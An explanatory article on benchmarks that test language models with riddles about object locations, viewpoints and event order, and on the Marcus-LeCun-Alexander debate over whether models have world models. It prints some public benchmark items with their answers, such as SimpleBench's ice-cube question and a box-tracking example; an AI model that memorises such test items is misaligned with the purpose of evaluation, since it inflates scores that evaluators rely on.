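# Testing language models with riddles about where things are, how they move and what happened first

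## What the riddles ask and how they are built

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. At each step it calculates, from all the text so far, how likely each possible next piece is, then picks one. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and usually train it further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People often test these models with riddles about everyday scenes. An object starts somewhere, a few things happen, and the question is where the object ends up, whose left it is on, or what happened first. The riddles rarely need specialist knowledge, and many are two or three sentences long.

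The riddles are interesting because of what a right answer might reveal about a language model. The model could answer well because it has a world model, an internal representation of a situation that it can update as events occur and use to predict what follows. It could also answer well because its training data contained many similar stories with similar endings.

Suppose a person leaves their keys in a coat pocket and then takes the coat to the dry cleaner's. The story doesn't say where the keys are now, but anyone who pictures the scene knows they are at the cleaner's and can predict that the person may have trouble getting in at home that evening. A scene's state is the full list of facts about it at one moment, such as the keys being in the pocket and the coat in the wardrobe. State tracking means working out the current state from an initial description and a sequence of changes.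 A system with a world model should be able to do this even for stories unlike any it met in training, with odd objects in odd places.

Training a model only to predict the next word might still give it a world model, since a program that kept track of the keys would predict the rest of the story better than one that did not. It is hard to tell whether this has happened, because a model may get the right answer through a shortcut, a surface regularity that works without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. In the story of the keys, a model can answer correctly by naming the last place mentioned. That shortcut gives the wrong answer if the story has an added sentence in which the owner walks on to the library.

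### What a solver has to work out

The simplest riddles describe people or things moving and then ask where one of them is. Several examples come from bAbI, a collection of test tasks that Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) described in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. In one of them, Mary goes to the bathroom, John goes to the hallway and Mary travels to the office, and the question is where Mary is. The solver has to replace Mary's old location with her new one and ignore John.

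Riddles about support and gravity rely on facts that the text leaves out. In a familiar one, someone puts a marble in a cup, turns the cup upside down on a table, then picks the cup up and puts it in a microwave. An ordinary cup has no lid, so the marble rests on the table once the cup is upside down, and it stays there when the cup is lifted. The answer is the table, although the microwave is the last place mentioned and the marble was last described as being in the cup. Phil Nguyen, who makes videos of himself asking chatbots odd questions, asked several of them how to drink from a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom. Such a cup is simply upside down, but according to IBM, the chatbots replied that nobody could drink from it.

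Support riddles are also well suited to templates. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) has very short items about a character named Ali. In one, the cup is on the floor when Ali bumps the table, so the bump should not affect it, whereas a cup on the table might have fallen. In another, Ali knocks over an empty cup, and the table should stay dry.

Some objects move because something else carries them. In a bAbI item, John picks up an apple, goes to the office, then goes to the kitchen and drops the apple. The question is where the apple was before the kitchen. The answer is the office, but this isn't stated, so the solver has to infer the apple's position from John's. A single rule isn't enough for all such riddles, because "contents go where their container goes" holds for an apple in a hand or keys in a pocket but not for a marble under an upturned cup.

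Other riddles require a decision that depends on a presence constraint, an unstated requirement that an object be at a certain place for an action to work. For example, someone who wants a key copied has to bring the key to the shop. The best-known riddle of this kind is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. A solver who considers only the distance will overlook the need to bring the car.

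Viewpoint riddles change the observer but not the scene. If Anna and Ben face each other across a table, a cup near Anna's left hand is near Ben's right. Compass directions are the same for every observer, but they reverse when the question swaps the two places. If the office is north of the bedroom, the bedroom is south of the office. In a harder bAbI task, the model has to give a route. If the kitchen is north of the hallway and the den is east of the hallway, the way from the den to the kitchen is west and then north.

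Every one of these riddles involves time through the order of its sentences, but some test it directly by telling events out of order. For example, Julie went to the park in the afternoon, was at school yesterday and went to the cinema this evening. Where was she before the park? The answer is school, which is mentioned after the park. Duration also matters because some changes take time. Ice left in a hot pan is still ice after a few seconds but is water after several minutes.

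### Questions written by hand

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test with over 200 questions, which the SimpleBench Team wrote by hand. The questions fall into three categories: spatio-temporal reasoning, social intelligence, and trick questions, which the team calls linguistic adversarial robustness. A model's total score therefore depends only partly on how it reasons about objects and events. The questions are in ordinary prose and need no more than a high-school education.

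Nearly all of the questions are private. Philip, of the AI Explained channel, wrote in *Simple Bench*, an early page about the test, that this was to avoid contamination, which is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. He also had people with PhDs in several fields check the questions.

The SimpleBench Team's *Simple Bench Public* collects the ten public questions. In the first, Beth puts four whole ice cubes in a frying pan at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, some more at the start of the third and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five cubes per minute while the pan is frying an egg. The model has to work out how many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute.

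The most realistic answer is zero, because the pan is hot enough to fry an egg and a cube that has spent a minute in it is no longer whole. A solver can correctly calculate that Beth added 11 cubes in the third minute, since an average of five over four minutes makes 20 in all and nine went in during the first two. But this only counts the cubes that went in, and the question is how many whole ones are left.

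Each question has six options, labelled A to F. Epoch AI, a research group that collects AI test results, gives the exact number of questions as 213 on its *SimpleBench* page. The page also includes the instruction given to the model, which is to choose the most realistic answer, think step by step and finish with a letter. Without the word "realistic", a model could defend the answer 20 by treating the question as a school mathematics problem in which ice does not melt.

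With six options, a model that guessed at random would be right about 17% of the time, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with that chance level. On a short test, a guesser can score well above chance by luck. Someone guessing on the ten public questions would get four or more right about 7% of the time, so a result on those ten alone is weak evidence. Over 213 questions, a guesser would almost never get 40% right.

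A language model usually picks its next piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most likely choice. SimpleBench runs typically use a temperature of 0.7, at which a model can give different answers to the same question. The team therefore runs every question five times and reports the average accuracy. If a model picks the right letter in three of the five runs, the question contributes 0.6 of a mark.

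An average score doesn't show how consistent a model is. A model that is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest gets the same score as one with a 60% chance of getting each question right, though the first is far more dependable. More runs also don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 213 questions. For a model near 80%, ordinary sampling theory puts that standard error at nearly three percentage points. This matters when comparing the leading scores, since the best model on the team's current list has 81.9% and the nine people in its human sample averaged 83.7%.

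### Questions written by a program

bAbI, created by Weston and colleagues, then at Facebook AI Research, is the ancestor of most generated tests of this sort. Its stories come from a program that simulates a small world, much like an old text adventure game. Characters go to places, pick things up, put them down and hand them to each other. A few constraints stop them from doing impossible things, such as dropping an object they are not holding or taking one that somebody else has. The program turns each command into an English sentence and varies the verbs, so "get" may come out as "picked up" or "grabbed". Because it tracks where everything is, it can calculate the answer to any question about location.

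Weston and colleagues made 20 types of task in this way, including counting, negation, relative size, position, path finding and the order of events. They wanted each task to test one skill as separately as possible, as software engineers test one function at a time, so that a failure would point to a particular weakness. Each answer is a single word or a short list, and is either right or wrong. The vocabulary is about 150 words, and a task typically has four characters, six locations and three objects. They also released the tasks in Hindi and in English with the words shuffled. A program that learned from nothing should do about equally well on all three versions, while one that brought outside knowledge of English would not.

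Large language models learn a great deal about the world from their training data, and a good test has to account for this. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, pointed out that a model may have learned that eggs often end up in a bowl, and could then answer a question about a recipe without following the recipe. A single word can also reveal the answer. After "drain the fourth beaker", that beaker is empty, whatever was in it before. Kim and Schuster wanted a task in which neither kind of clue would help.

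Kim and Schuster used seven numbered boxes. A program fills them at random with objects from a list of 100 common nouns for things that would plausibly fit in a box, such as a book, a rock or a brain. No box may hold more than three objects. The program then performs twelve operations, each chosen at random from those possible at that point. An operation puts a new object into a box, removes one or more objects from a box, or moves objects from one box to another. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains" for every box, at the start and again after every operation. This gives 7 × 13 = 91 test items for each history of operations, and Kim and Schuster generated 2,200 histories.

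*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a short example of the task. At the start, the apple is in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, and the clock and the jar in Box 2. Boxes 3 to 6 hold a television, a brain, a book and a pin. Three operations follow, and the question is what Box 1 contains.

| Event | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 | Boxes 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
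| Start | apple | peach | clock, jar | one object each |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar | no change |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock | no change |
| Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1 | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock | no change |

The correct answer is the peach, the watch and the apple. Finding it takes three sentences, and the sentence about the jar is irrelevant. "The watch and the apple" would be wrong because it leaves out what was in the box at the start, as would "the peach", which omits everything that happened afterwards.

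Kim and Schuster count an answer as correct only if it names every object in the box and no others, though the order does not matter and "watch" is treated the same as "the watch". This is exact-match accuracy, the share of answers in which every part of the required state is correct. It is strict but reasonable for the boxes, since a solver that tracked the changes should be able to list every object. However, it can also penalise errors that don't come from poor tracking. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), which reused the task, found that smaller models often strayed from the required format or left some boxes out. Scorers then have to decide whether a missing box is a tracking error or a formatting error.

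Models answer these riddles without a list of options, so the chance level is harder to define. A program that named objects at random from the whole story would almost never be right, so beating it would prove little. Kim and Schuster compared models with a better-informed guesser, which names up to three objects from those that appear in the same clauses as the box. For Box 1 in the example, those are only the peach, the watch and the apple, and the guesser is right whenever it names all three. A model has to beat this guesser to show that it does more than pick out words that occur near "Box 1".

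### Why unchanged boxes need a score of their own

If the question were about Box 3, the answer would be the television, because the box held it at the start and never changed. A model can find that answer by copying the opening description and ignoring every operation. Four of the seven boxes in the example never change, so if the questions covered the final contents of every box, a model that can't track anything would still get four out of seven right, or 57%. A reader who saw only that score would wrongly conclude that the model had a moderate ability to follow events.

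The same problem had already made an earlier study by Li and colleagues look like good evidence of state tracking. Kim and Schuster reanalysed that study before building the boxes. Li and colleagues had trained a small classifier to read the contents of seven beakers from a language model's internal activity while the text described someone pouring and draining liquids. The classifier was right about 75 to 76% of the time. But each instruction affected at most two beakers, and 62.7% of the questions concerned a beaker whose contents were the same as at the start. Another 24.9% concerned beakers that had ended up empty, which a single instruction could reveal. Only 12.4% of the questions required combining the starting contents with later changes. The classifier was right on 3.1% of these, compared with 86.8% of the other questions.

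For the boxes, Kim and Schuster therefore reported results for changed and unchanged contents separately, and broke both down by the number of operations that had affected the box. Flan-T5, an openly available model from Google, had consistently high accuracy when a box's final contents matched its initial contents and consistently low accuracy when they did not, because it was copying the opening description. A total score would have combined the two results, and including more unchanged boxes in the test would have raised it.

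Other versions are harder to solve by searching for an object's name, because some of the relevant sentences leave out all or part of it. In one, an operation may read "Move contents of Box 2 to Box 5" without listing the contents, so the solver has to know what is in Box 2 at that moment. In another, there may be a big brain and a small brain, and the text says just "the brain" when only one of them is in the box.

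### Order and duration

The boxes involve time only as a sequence of steps. Real events last for a while and can overlap, touch or contain one another. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) tested how well language models handle such relations, as well as spatial ones, using several formal systems that logicians and computer scientists developed decades earlier.

The best known of these systems for time is Allen's interval algebra. An interval is a stretch of time with a beginning and an end, and exactly one of 13 relations holds between any two intervals. Interval A is before interval B if A ends before B begins, and A meets B if A ends at the moment B begins. A overlaps B if A begins first and ends partway through B. A starts B if they begin together and A ends first, and A finishes B if A begins later and they end together. A is during B if A begins after B begins and ends before B ends.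 Each of these six relations has a converse, as "after" is the converse of "before", and the thirteenth relation is equality.

Reasoning with intervals mostly means composition, which is working out what relations could hold between A and C from the relation between A and B and the relation between B and C. Suppose a meeting ends when a coffee break begins, and the break falls during Maria's visit to the office. In the terms of the algebra, A meets B and B falls during C. If the visit runs from 10:00 to 12:00 and the break from 11:00 to 11:15, the meeting ends at 11:00, during the visit, but its start time is unknown. It overlaps the visit if it began at 9:30, starts the visit if it began at 10:00, and falls during the visit if it began at 10:30. The other ten relations are impossible because none of them allows the meeting to end partway through the visit. A complete answer must therefore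 give all three relations, "overlaps, starts or during".

A more detailed system, INDU, adds duration. It has 25 relations because it divides cases such as "before" and "overlaps" according to whether the first interval is shorter than the second, equal to it or longer. "During" is not divided, because an interval inside another must be shorter. Cohn and Blackwell nevertheless counted 174 cases in which models used a relation that does not exist in INDU, where one interval falls during another but is longer than it.

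The benchmark covers nine systems, three for time and six for space, with 102 relations between them. Each relation has one question about its converse and one about its conceptual neighbours, meaning the relations that could come next if the intervals or regions shifted or stretched gradually. "Before" can turn into "overlaps" only by passing through "meets", for example. The other 1,602 of the 1,806 questions are compositions. The answers come from published tables and existing reasoning software, apart from one set that the authors calculated. Each prompt starts a fresh conversation and explains the relations before presenting one question. Some versions replace the relations' names with invented words, generated from letter patterns in *Pride and Prejudice*, so that a model cannot simply look for a familiar term.

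An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected answer exactly. The answer to a composition question could be any non-empty set of the 13 interval relations, so a random guess has one chance in 8,191 (2¹³ − 1) of being right, compared with one in 13 for a converse question, which has a single answer. Cohn and Blackwell had earlier used a more lenient measure that gave some credit for a nearly complete set, but they came to think it was too generous. They argue that ordinary reasoning software gets every one of these questions right once someone has translated them into symbols, and that a language model offered as a substitute should meet the same standard.

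They tested 32 models, the newest from December 2025. All scored above the guess rate, but none got everything right. GPT-5.2, set to high reasoning effort, did best with about 92%, compared with 6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is about two years older. In three runs on Allen's intervals, GPT-5.2 got 193, 193 and 192 of 195 answers right, and six of its seven errors concerned neighbours. On INDU it got 660, 661 and 664 of 675 right. It did worst on a spatial system with 22 relations between regions that may have hollows.

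Older and smaller models made more basic mistakes. When told that one moment coincides with a second and the second with a third, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered that the first might be earlier or later than the third. GPT-5.1 scored 22%, well below both its predecessor and its successor. It used an average of 24 tokens per answer, compared with over 4,000 for GPT-5, so it was evidently answering without working anything out. Scores on this benchmark therefore depend on a model's settings, which can matter as much as the choice of model.

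The headline number is an average over all questions, and two-thirds of them come from INDU and the 22-relation spatial system, because the number of compositions grows with the square of the number of relations. A model that was good at simple time order but poor at hollow regions would therefore get little credit for its grasp of time order.

The repeated runs are more informative here than on SimpleBench because Cohn and Blackwell also checked whether the model got the same questions right each time. On the 22-relation system, GPT-5.2 averaged 78%, but it answered only 67% of the questions correctly in all three runs. On average, then, a single run would have counted as correct about 11% of the questions that the model did not reliably get right. Setting the temperature to zero, where a model allowed it, did not remove the variation. Cohn and Blackwell wanted three runs for every model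 but could not afford them, because one pass through the benchmark with OpenAI's o1 cost $560.

### Choosing between the two methods

Hand-written questions are closer to the situations in which people use common sense. Beth's frying pan involves heat, melting, counting and the passage of time, and the question doesn't state which of them matters. The boxes involve none of this. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) argues that following objects through "Box 1" and "Box 2" is quite unlike the way readers update their understanding, unprompted, as they follow a story. It found that language models performed far better on more natural narratives than earlier work with the boxes had suggested. The boxes may therefore understate what a model can do with ordinary text, but they were chosen to stop models from getting help from such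 text. Both concerns are legitimate, but a single test can't use ordinary text and also rule out the help it gives.

Generated tests have a clearer advantage in the answer key. In the boxes test, the location of the peach is beyond dispute. The key to a hand-written riddle depends on assumptions that the author expects readers to share, such as that the cup has no lid, that the pan was hot before the ice went in, and that nobody held the marble in place. Expert checking and an instruction to be realistic reduce the room for argument but don't eliminate it. Programs can also be wrong, though, and their errors repeat across many items. StepGame, an earlier generated test about chains of directions, had mistakes in the templates that turned its facts into English, and Cohn and Blackwell note that some of its supposed ten-step questions need fewer steps.

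Hand-written questions take longer to replace than generated ones. A team that has published its hand-written questions, or suspects that they have leaked, has to write new ones and have them checked again. SimpleBench keeps all but ten of its questions private for this reason. The box questions are generated, so a researcher can make new ones by changing a setting. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) raised the number of operations from 12 to 32 and required the contents of every box instead of one.

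New items can still resemble old ones, though. Every history of the boxes follows the same few sentence patterns, which a model can learn. When Kim and Schuster trained T5, a fairly small language model, on examples of the task, it became almost perfect on histories it had never seen. Its accuracy fell substantially when the test used different wording from the training examples, with "containers" instead of "boxes" and "pick up" instead of "move".

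## The case that failed riddles show a missing world model

Sceptics about language models expect results like the drop in T5's accuracy when "boxes" became "containers". They think a model trained on text learns how words go together but has no representation of the things the words describe. Fluent writing can hide this, so they look for questions that anybody who pictured the scene would get right.

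### Keys at the pub and clothes at the cleaner's

The best-known sceptic is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur. His January 2020 article in The Gradient, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, described informal tests of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million websites. GPT-2 continued a user's text rather than replying to it as a chatbot would, so Marcus typed the beginnings of short stories and let the model finish them.

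*My Bet*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a riddle in which the narrator leaves their keys at a booth in the back of a pub, on an army base near an old mill town, and goes home. The prompt ends with "My keys are now", and GPT-2 continued with "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere". GPT-2 also miscounted small numbers of objects. It answered five when one trophy was added to two on a table, and 24 when four plates held one cookie each.

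Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, attributed the early failures to a quirk of numbers. Marcus therefore wrote more prompts about people, animals, objects and places, and found that GPT-2 still failed more often than not. Its answers also changed between attempts at the same prompt. Marcus told the model that a man came from Delphi, in Greece, and a woman from Venice, in Italy, and asked which language the man most likely spoke. In three attempts, GPT-2 answered Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic".

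*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) added an example in which the narrator dropped some clothes off at the dry cleaner's yesterday, hasn't picked them up yet, and asks where they are. GPT-2 answered "at my mom's house". In another example, six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, and GPT-2 gave the total as seventeen. Marcus noticed that the model got the category right both times, answering with a place in the first case and a number in the second. It had learned how such sentences usually go without following what happened in them.

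Marcus argues that knowing where the clothes are requires an internal model of the world and a way of updating it, and that GPT-2 has neither. A video game has both, since it stores each character's location and possessions and updates them as the player acts. SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote around 1971, also had both. It kept a record of some stacked blocks and reasoned about them.

Marcus also had a reason to doubt that more training would fix the problem. In an experiment from the 1990s, a simple neural network learned to copy binary numbers from examples that were all even and so ended in 0. It could copy new even numbers, but when the input was 1111 it typically produced 1110. A person would infer from the same examples that the last digit should be copied like the others. If language models learn this way, they will do well on stories that resemble their training data and badly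 on others that follow the same rule. This is only an analogy, though, because the network was far smaller than GPT-2 and had a different design.

In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many adjustable values as GPT-2, so testing it could show whether a larger model would do better. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested it and described the results that August in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts.

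When the narrator asked where the clothes were, GPT-3 replied "I have a lot of clothes." Marcus and Davis judged that it was evading the question and had failed to track the objects. In another prompt, the table for a dinner party was too wide for the doorway. GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw and removing the top half. Marcus and Davis pointed out that you could tip the table on its side or take its legs off, that half a door would still be in the way, and that a table saw can't cut a door that is still standing. GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" to continue a third story, in which someone with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it.

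Marcus and Davis thought GPT-3 produced that last sentence because words about dying often follow words like those in the prompt, as in stories where someone can't smell a drink, swallows it anyway and dies. They concluded that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more", without inferring that grape juice is a drink.

Marcus and Davis also considered the obvious defence that GPT-3 knew the answer but misunderstood what they wanted. When they rewrote the grape juice story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They replied that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3, but a weaker argument that the model had no knowledge of grape juice, because something in it made the right answer more likely once the question was clear.

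The article printed only failures, but the full results were mixed. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, report 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 2020, from 157 runs of about 80 examples. GPT-3 answered the question about frogs correctly in 2020, but a newer version got it wrong when Davis and Marcus repeated the tests in 2022. A model that succeeds nearly half the time on questions its critics wrote is unreliable, but it is hard to say that it has no grasp of the scenes unless shortcuts can explain most of its successes.

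### What text leaves out

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, came to agree with Marcus that language models lack a proper world model, but for a different reason. In the *Yann LeCun* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun argued that babies learn how the world works mostly by watching it, since they can hardly act in their first months. This background knowledge lets a teenager learn to drive in about 20 hours. A learner on a cliff road already knows that turning the wheel towards the edge will send the car over, but a system that learns only by trial and error would have to go over the cliff thousands of times to learn this. LeCun said that the most intelligent AI systems had less common sense than a house cat, which has no language.

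A language model learns from what people write, and people rarely write down what everybody knows. LeCun's best-known example, from 2022, is that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. He believed that no text explains this, and that even a far more powerful successor to GPT-3 would therefore never learn it from text.

This prediction failed quickly. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could both correctly answer that the object would move with the table. Text may seldom state this fact, but many sentences depend on it, such as one about someone wheeling in a trolley with the tea on it. A model trained to predict such sentences can pick up the fact indirectly. It is unclear how much the success proves, because LeCun's example had spread online by then. LeCun's broader argument also covers the physical judgement needed to push a table across a room without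 spilling anything, which a correct sentence about a table does not demonstrate.

In the article for The Gradient, Marcus called it absurd to blame the failures on text, because readers understand scenes from text all the time. The six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn" needs no pictures. In the February 2020 paper, Marcus added that blind children develop rich internal models without any visual input. But those readers have lived in the world, and blind children handle objects, so neither example shows that text alone would be enough for a learner.

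Marcus and LeCun also disagree about prediction. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that prediction is only one component of understanding, since people readily understand sentences that surprise them. LeCun calls the ability to predict the essence of intelligence and accepts that intelligence may be "just statistics" of a particular kind, but he thinks language models predict the wrong thing. Marcus wants AI to combine learning with the explicit knowledge and reasoning used in older AI programs.

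LeCun has since made the argument more precise by defining a world model in *Learning Abstractions*, an interview by James Manyika of Google (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). A world model takes the current state of the world, sₜ, and an imagined action, aₜ, and predicts the resulting state, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). A system with such a model can plan by predicting the results of different actions and choosing those that lead to its goal. LeCun says that a pure language model can't do this, though developers can add a search that generates many candidate answers and picks the best.

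This definition is demanding because a language model could accurately track where the keys are and still choose actions poorly. A riddle only about location therefore tests just part of what LeCun means.

LeCun doesn't think a language model trained on video would do much better if it tried to predict every detail, because nobody can predict every pixel of the next few seconds. He thinks the system should learn a simplified description that leaves out the unpredictable details, and predict that instead. Researchers at Meta built a system called V-JEPA 2 this way. According to their summary, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, it learned from over a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot video. It could then pick up objects and put them down using robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its data.

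The same post quotes LeCun saying in May 2025 that scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI. He left Meta after 12 years to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs. In December 2025, he was still saying in The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025) that scaling up language models would never work. However, he has no doubt that machines of some other kind will eventually match people in every domain.

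### The frame problem

The difficulty of tracking a changing scene is much older than language models. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two founders of the logical approach to AI, named one part of this difficulty the frame problem. They wanted to describe the world in logic so that a program could work out the results of an action. A rule might be that if you move a cup to the shelf, it is then on the shelf. It is obvious to a person that the cup is still blue, the door is still shut and the cat is still asleep, but none of this follows logically from the rule.

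One solution is to write down everything that each action leaves unchanged, but the list soon grows very long. With m kinds of action and n kinds of fact, it may need up to m × n statements, so twenty actions and fifty facts could need a thousand.

A more compact solution is to assume that everything stays as it was unless a rule changes it. This works for the numbered boxes, where an operation changes only the boxes it names. It fails for the keys in a coat pocket, because a rule for taking the coat to the cleaner's mentions only the coat, but the keys move too. The program must then account for indirect effects and identify which of them matter. Philosophers later used "frame problem" for the broader puzzle of how anyone picks out the few relevant facts from everything they know without checking them all.

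The sceptics' examples look like cases of the frame problem. Going home doesn't move keys that are still at the pub, and a night's delay doesn't move clothes that nobody has collected. The dining table and car wash riddles instead require judging which unstated facts matter. For the dining table, it helps to know that tables can tip and that their legs may come off, but not that table saws exist.

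But the frame problem first arose for programs that had explicit world models. McCarthy and Hayes's logical descriptions were the kind of structured representation that Marcus says GPT-2 lacks, and the difficulty was updating them correctly. A system with an explicit model can therefore still make this kind of mistake, so the mistake is not a sure sign that a system has no model.

### From a failure to a missing model

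In its boldest form, the sceptics' argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system with a world model would not fail so simple a case.
2. This system fails it.
3. So this system has no world model.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The second was clearly true of GPT-2 and the keys, but the first is doubtful, even by the sceptics' own account. Marcus writes that cognitive scientists universally recognise that people's and animals' internal models may be incomplete or inaccurate. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a driver's model of a car doesn't need to be very accurate to be useful. A world model with gaps will give wrong answers to questions that fall in those gaps, including some easy ones.

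A system might also have a good model and not always use it. Suppose a language model represents scenes correctly and relies on that representation 90% of the time, but otherwise writes whatever sounds familiar and gets the answer wrong. On 80 riddles it would fail about eight, and the chance that it would fail none is about one in 4,600, so a critic looking for an absurd answer would almost certainly find one. People make such mistakes too, as the human scores on SimpleBench show, and nobody supposes that they lack a world model.

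The rate and pattern of a model's failures are better evidence of whether it has a world model than a single failure is. If its answers change when only the names in a riddle change, a shortcut is a likely explanation. If its errors increase as the scene gets more complicated, it may have a world model with limited capacity.

In a more modest version of the argument, the first premise is that a system with a *reliable* world model would rarely fail such simple cases. A high failure rate then shows that the system lacks one. This version is convincing for GPT-2 and the GPT-3 of 2020, and it is often what Marcus argues. In 2020 Marcus called GPT-2's representations "thin and unreliable", which implies that it had some. At other times Marcus has gone further and claimed that GPT-2 simply doesn't have an internal model, which the examples alone don't justify.

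### A new failure for each repair

Newer models soon got many of these examples right. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reran Marcus's prompts in 2022 and reported that a later GPT-3 could say where the clothes were. Marcus, quoted in Alexander's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, agreed that newer models were more likely to answer any given example correctly, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone. Sceptics argue that if a developer fixes the laundry example and the next model fails on something equally simple, the developer hasn't fixed the underlying problem.

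In the interview with Manyika, LeCun gives a reason to expect this. Developers pay experts to write answers to common questions and train the model on them, but the questions people might ask are endless, so many unusual ones will always be missing from the training set. A model that had seemed very clever can then appear not to know something basic because nobody trained it on that version of the question.

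Marcus (2025) was still making the same case three years after the launch of ChatGPT, writing in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* of "Hundreds of models, always the same failure modes". He granted that the models had improved, but in degree rather than in kind. In his view, any normal seven-year-old has a rich model of objects and people, while GPT is "still just faking it".

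The reply has some force, because a repaired example is poor evidence that a model can handle the next one. But a good, imperfect world model would also produce a steady supply of new failures. A system that is right 99.9% of the time still gets about a thousand answers wrong in every million, and people share the silliest ones. The reply would count against such a system only if the new failures were about as common as the old ones and occurred on questions that were just as easy. A list of examples chosen because a model got them wrong can't establish either condition.

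There is also a risk that no result could count against the sceptics. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models…*, doubted that larger models would avoid all the blunders that Marcus and Davis had found, and thought that enormous training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a world model. If sceptics take a wrong answer as proof that the world model is missing, and a right one as proof only that the training data made up for it, the riddles cannot test whether a language model has a world model.

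Marcus has at least made predictions in advance. On Christmas Day 2022, before GPT-4 came out, Marcus predicted that its reasoning about the physical world would still be unreliable, and in the 2025 article judged this correct for GPT-4 and every model since. But Marcus didn't specify how many errors, or on what questions, would make a model unreliable. GPT-2 was unreliable by any reasonable standard, but whether a model that gets most such riddles right is unreliable depends on the threshold chosen.

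## The case that better models outgrow the failures

Scott Alexander drew the opposite lesson from the same history of failures and repairs. In a June 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, he described it as a cycle. A company releases an impressive AI system, and a critic, usually Marcus, finds simple tasks at which it fails badly. The critic argues that these tasks require true intelligence and that the system only matches patterns. Within a few months or years, somebody builds a bigger pattern-matcher that does the same tasks well. The critic then finds slightly harder tasks, and the cycle begins again. Alexander expected this to continue, so a later model would probably handle any task the newest one failed.

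### The old prompts on a newer model

Alexander had access to a more advanced version of GPT-3 than the one Marcus and Davis had tested, and he entered Marcus's prompts word for word. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the newer model got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking is. It correctly added one trophy to two to get three, and counted four cookies on four plates. GPT-2 had written that someone who drinks hydrochloric acid by the bottle will "get sick of it fast", while the newer model wrote that they will probably die.

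Both clear failures concerned where something had ended up. In one, a water bottle broke and all the water came out, but the model's answer left a third of a litre in the bottle. In the other, its answer put keys left at the pub in the narrator's purse. Alexander blamed the wording of the second prompt, because people who say where their keys are "now" usually mean that the keys have moved. When Alexander asked directly where someone's keys are if they leave them on a table in a bar and go home, the model's answer was the table in the bar.

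Alexander then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and gave the newer model 4.5 out of six. In its answers, the legs came off the dining table, the clothes were still at the dry cleaner's, and the person who drank cranberry and grape juice survived. The half mark was for a story about a lawyer whose only clean outfit is a bathing suit. The model had the lawyer wear it to court, but added that this would not normally be appropriate.

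Fifteen prompts are a small sample, and Alexander's marking was sometimes generous. In one answer he marked correct, the narrator grew up in Hamburg and speaks fluent German, but then says in German that they are not a native speaker.

Choosing only prompts that an older model had failed also exaggerates the improvement, because a model's answers vary between attempts. If GPT-3 had an even chance of passing each of the six prompts, it would pass three of them on average on a second attempt. It would probably fail some of them more often than that, so the effect may be smaller. Rerunning only old failures also can't show whether answers that used to be right have got worse, as GPT-3's answer to the frog riddle did.

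Alexander did check a simpler possibility, that OpenAI had added the answers to Marcus's famous examples by hand. For each prompt, he tried a similar one that Marcus had not published, and he concluded that OpenAI had not cheated. The post doesn't list these variants or their results, but the check was the right one, since a hand-written answer about dry cleaning would not help with a different errand.

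Alexander did not think that any of this proved Marcus wrong. The post describes an imaginary upgrade to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that answered with stock phrases. If you said "Hello" to ELIZA an hour into a conversation, it would greet you as if you had just arrived. A second version could keep track of the conversation's length and ask why you were saying hello again. This fix might even come about without anyone adding the behaviour by hand, but the new ELIZA would still have nothing like human intelligence. Alexander therefore claimed that Marcus's examples had not shown what language models lack, if they lack anything.

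### A bet about pictures

The post also announced a bet about image models that involved the same disagreement. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw everything a prompt mentioned but often combined the parts wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Surge AI, a company that evaluates models for their developers, compared this to treating the prompt as a bag of words, with no order or grammar. A reader called Vitor argued that getting such scenes right needed "an actual internal world model" and bet Alexander $100 that the problem would remain in three years.

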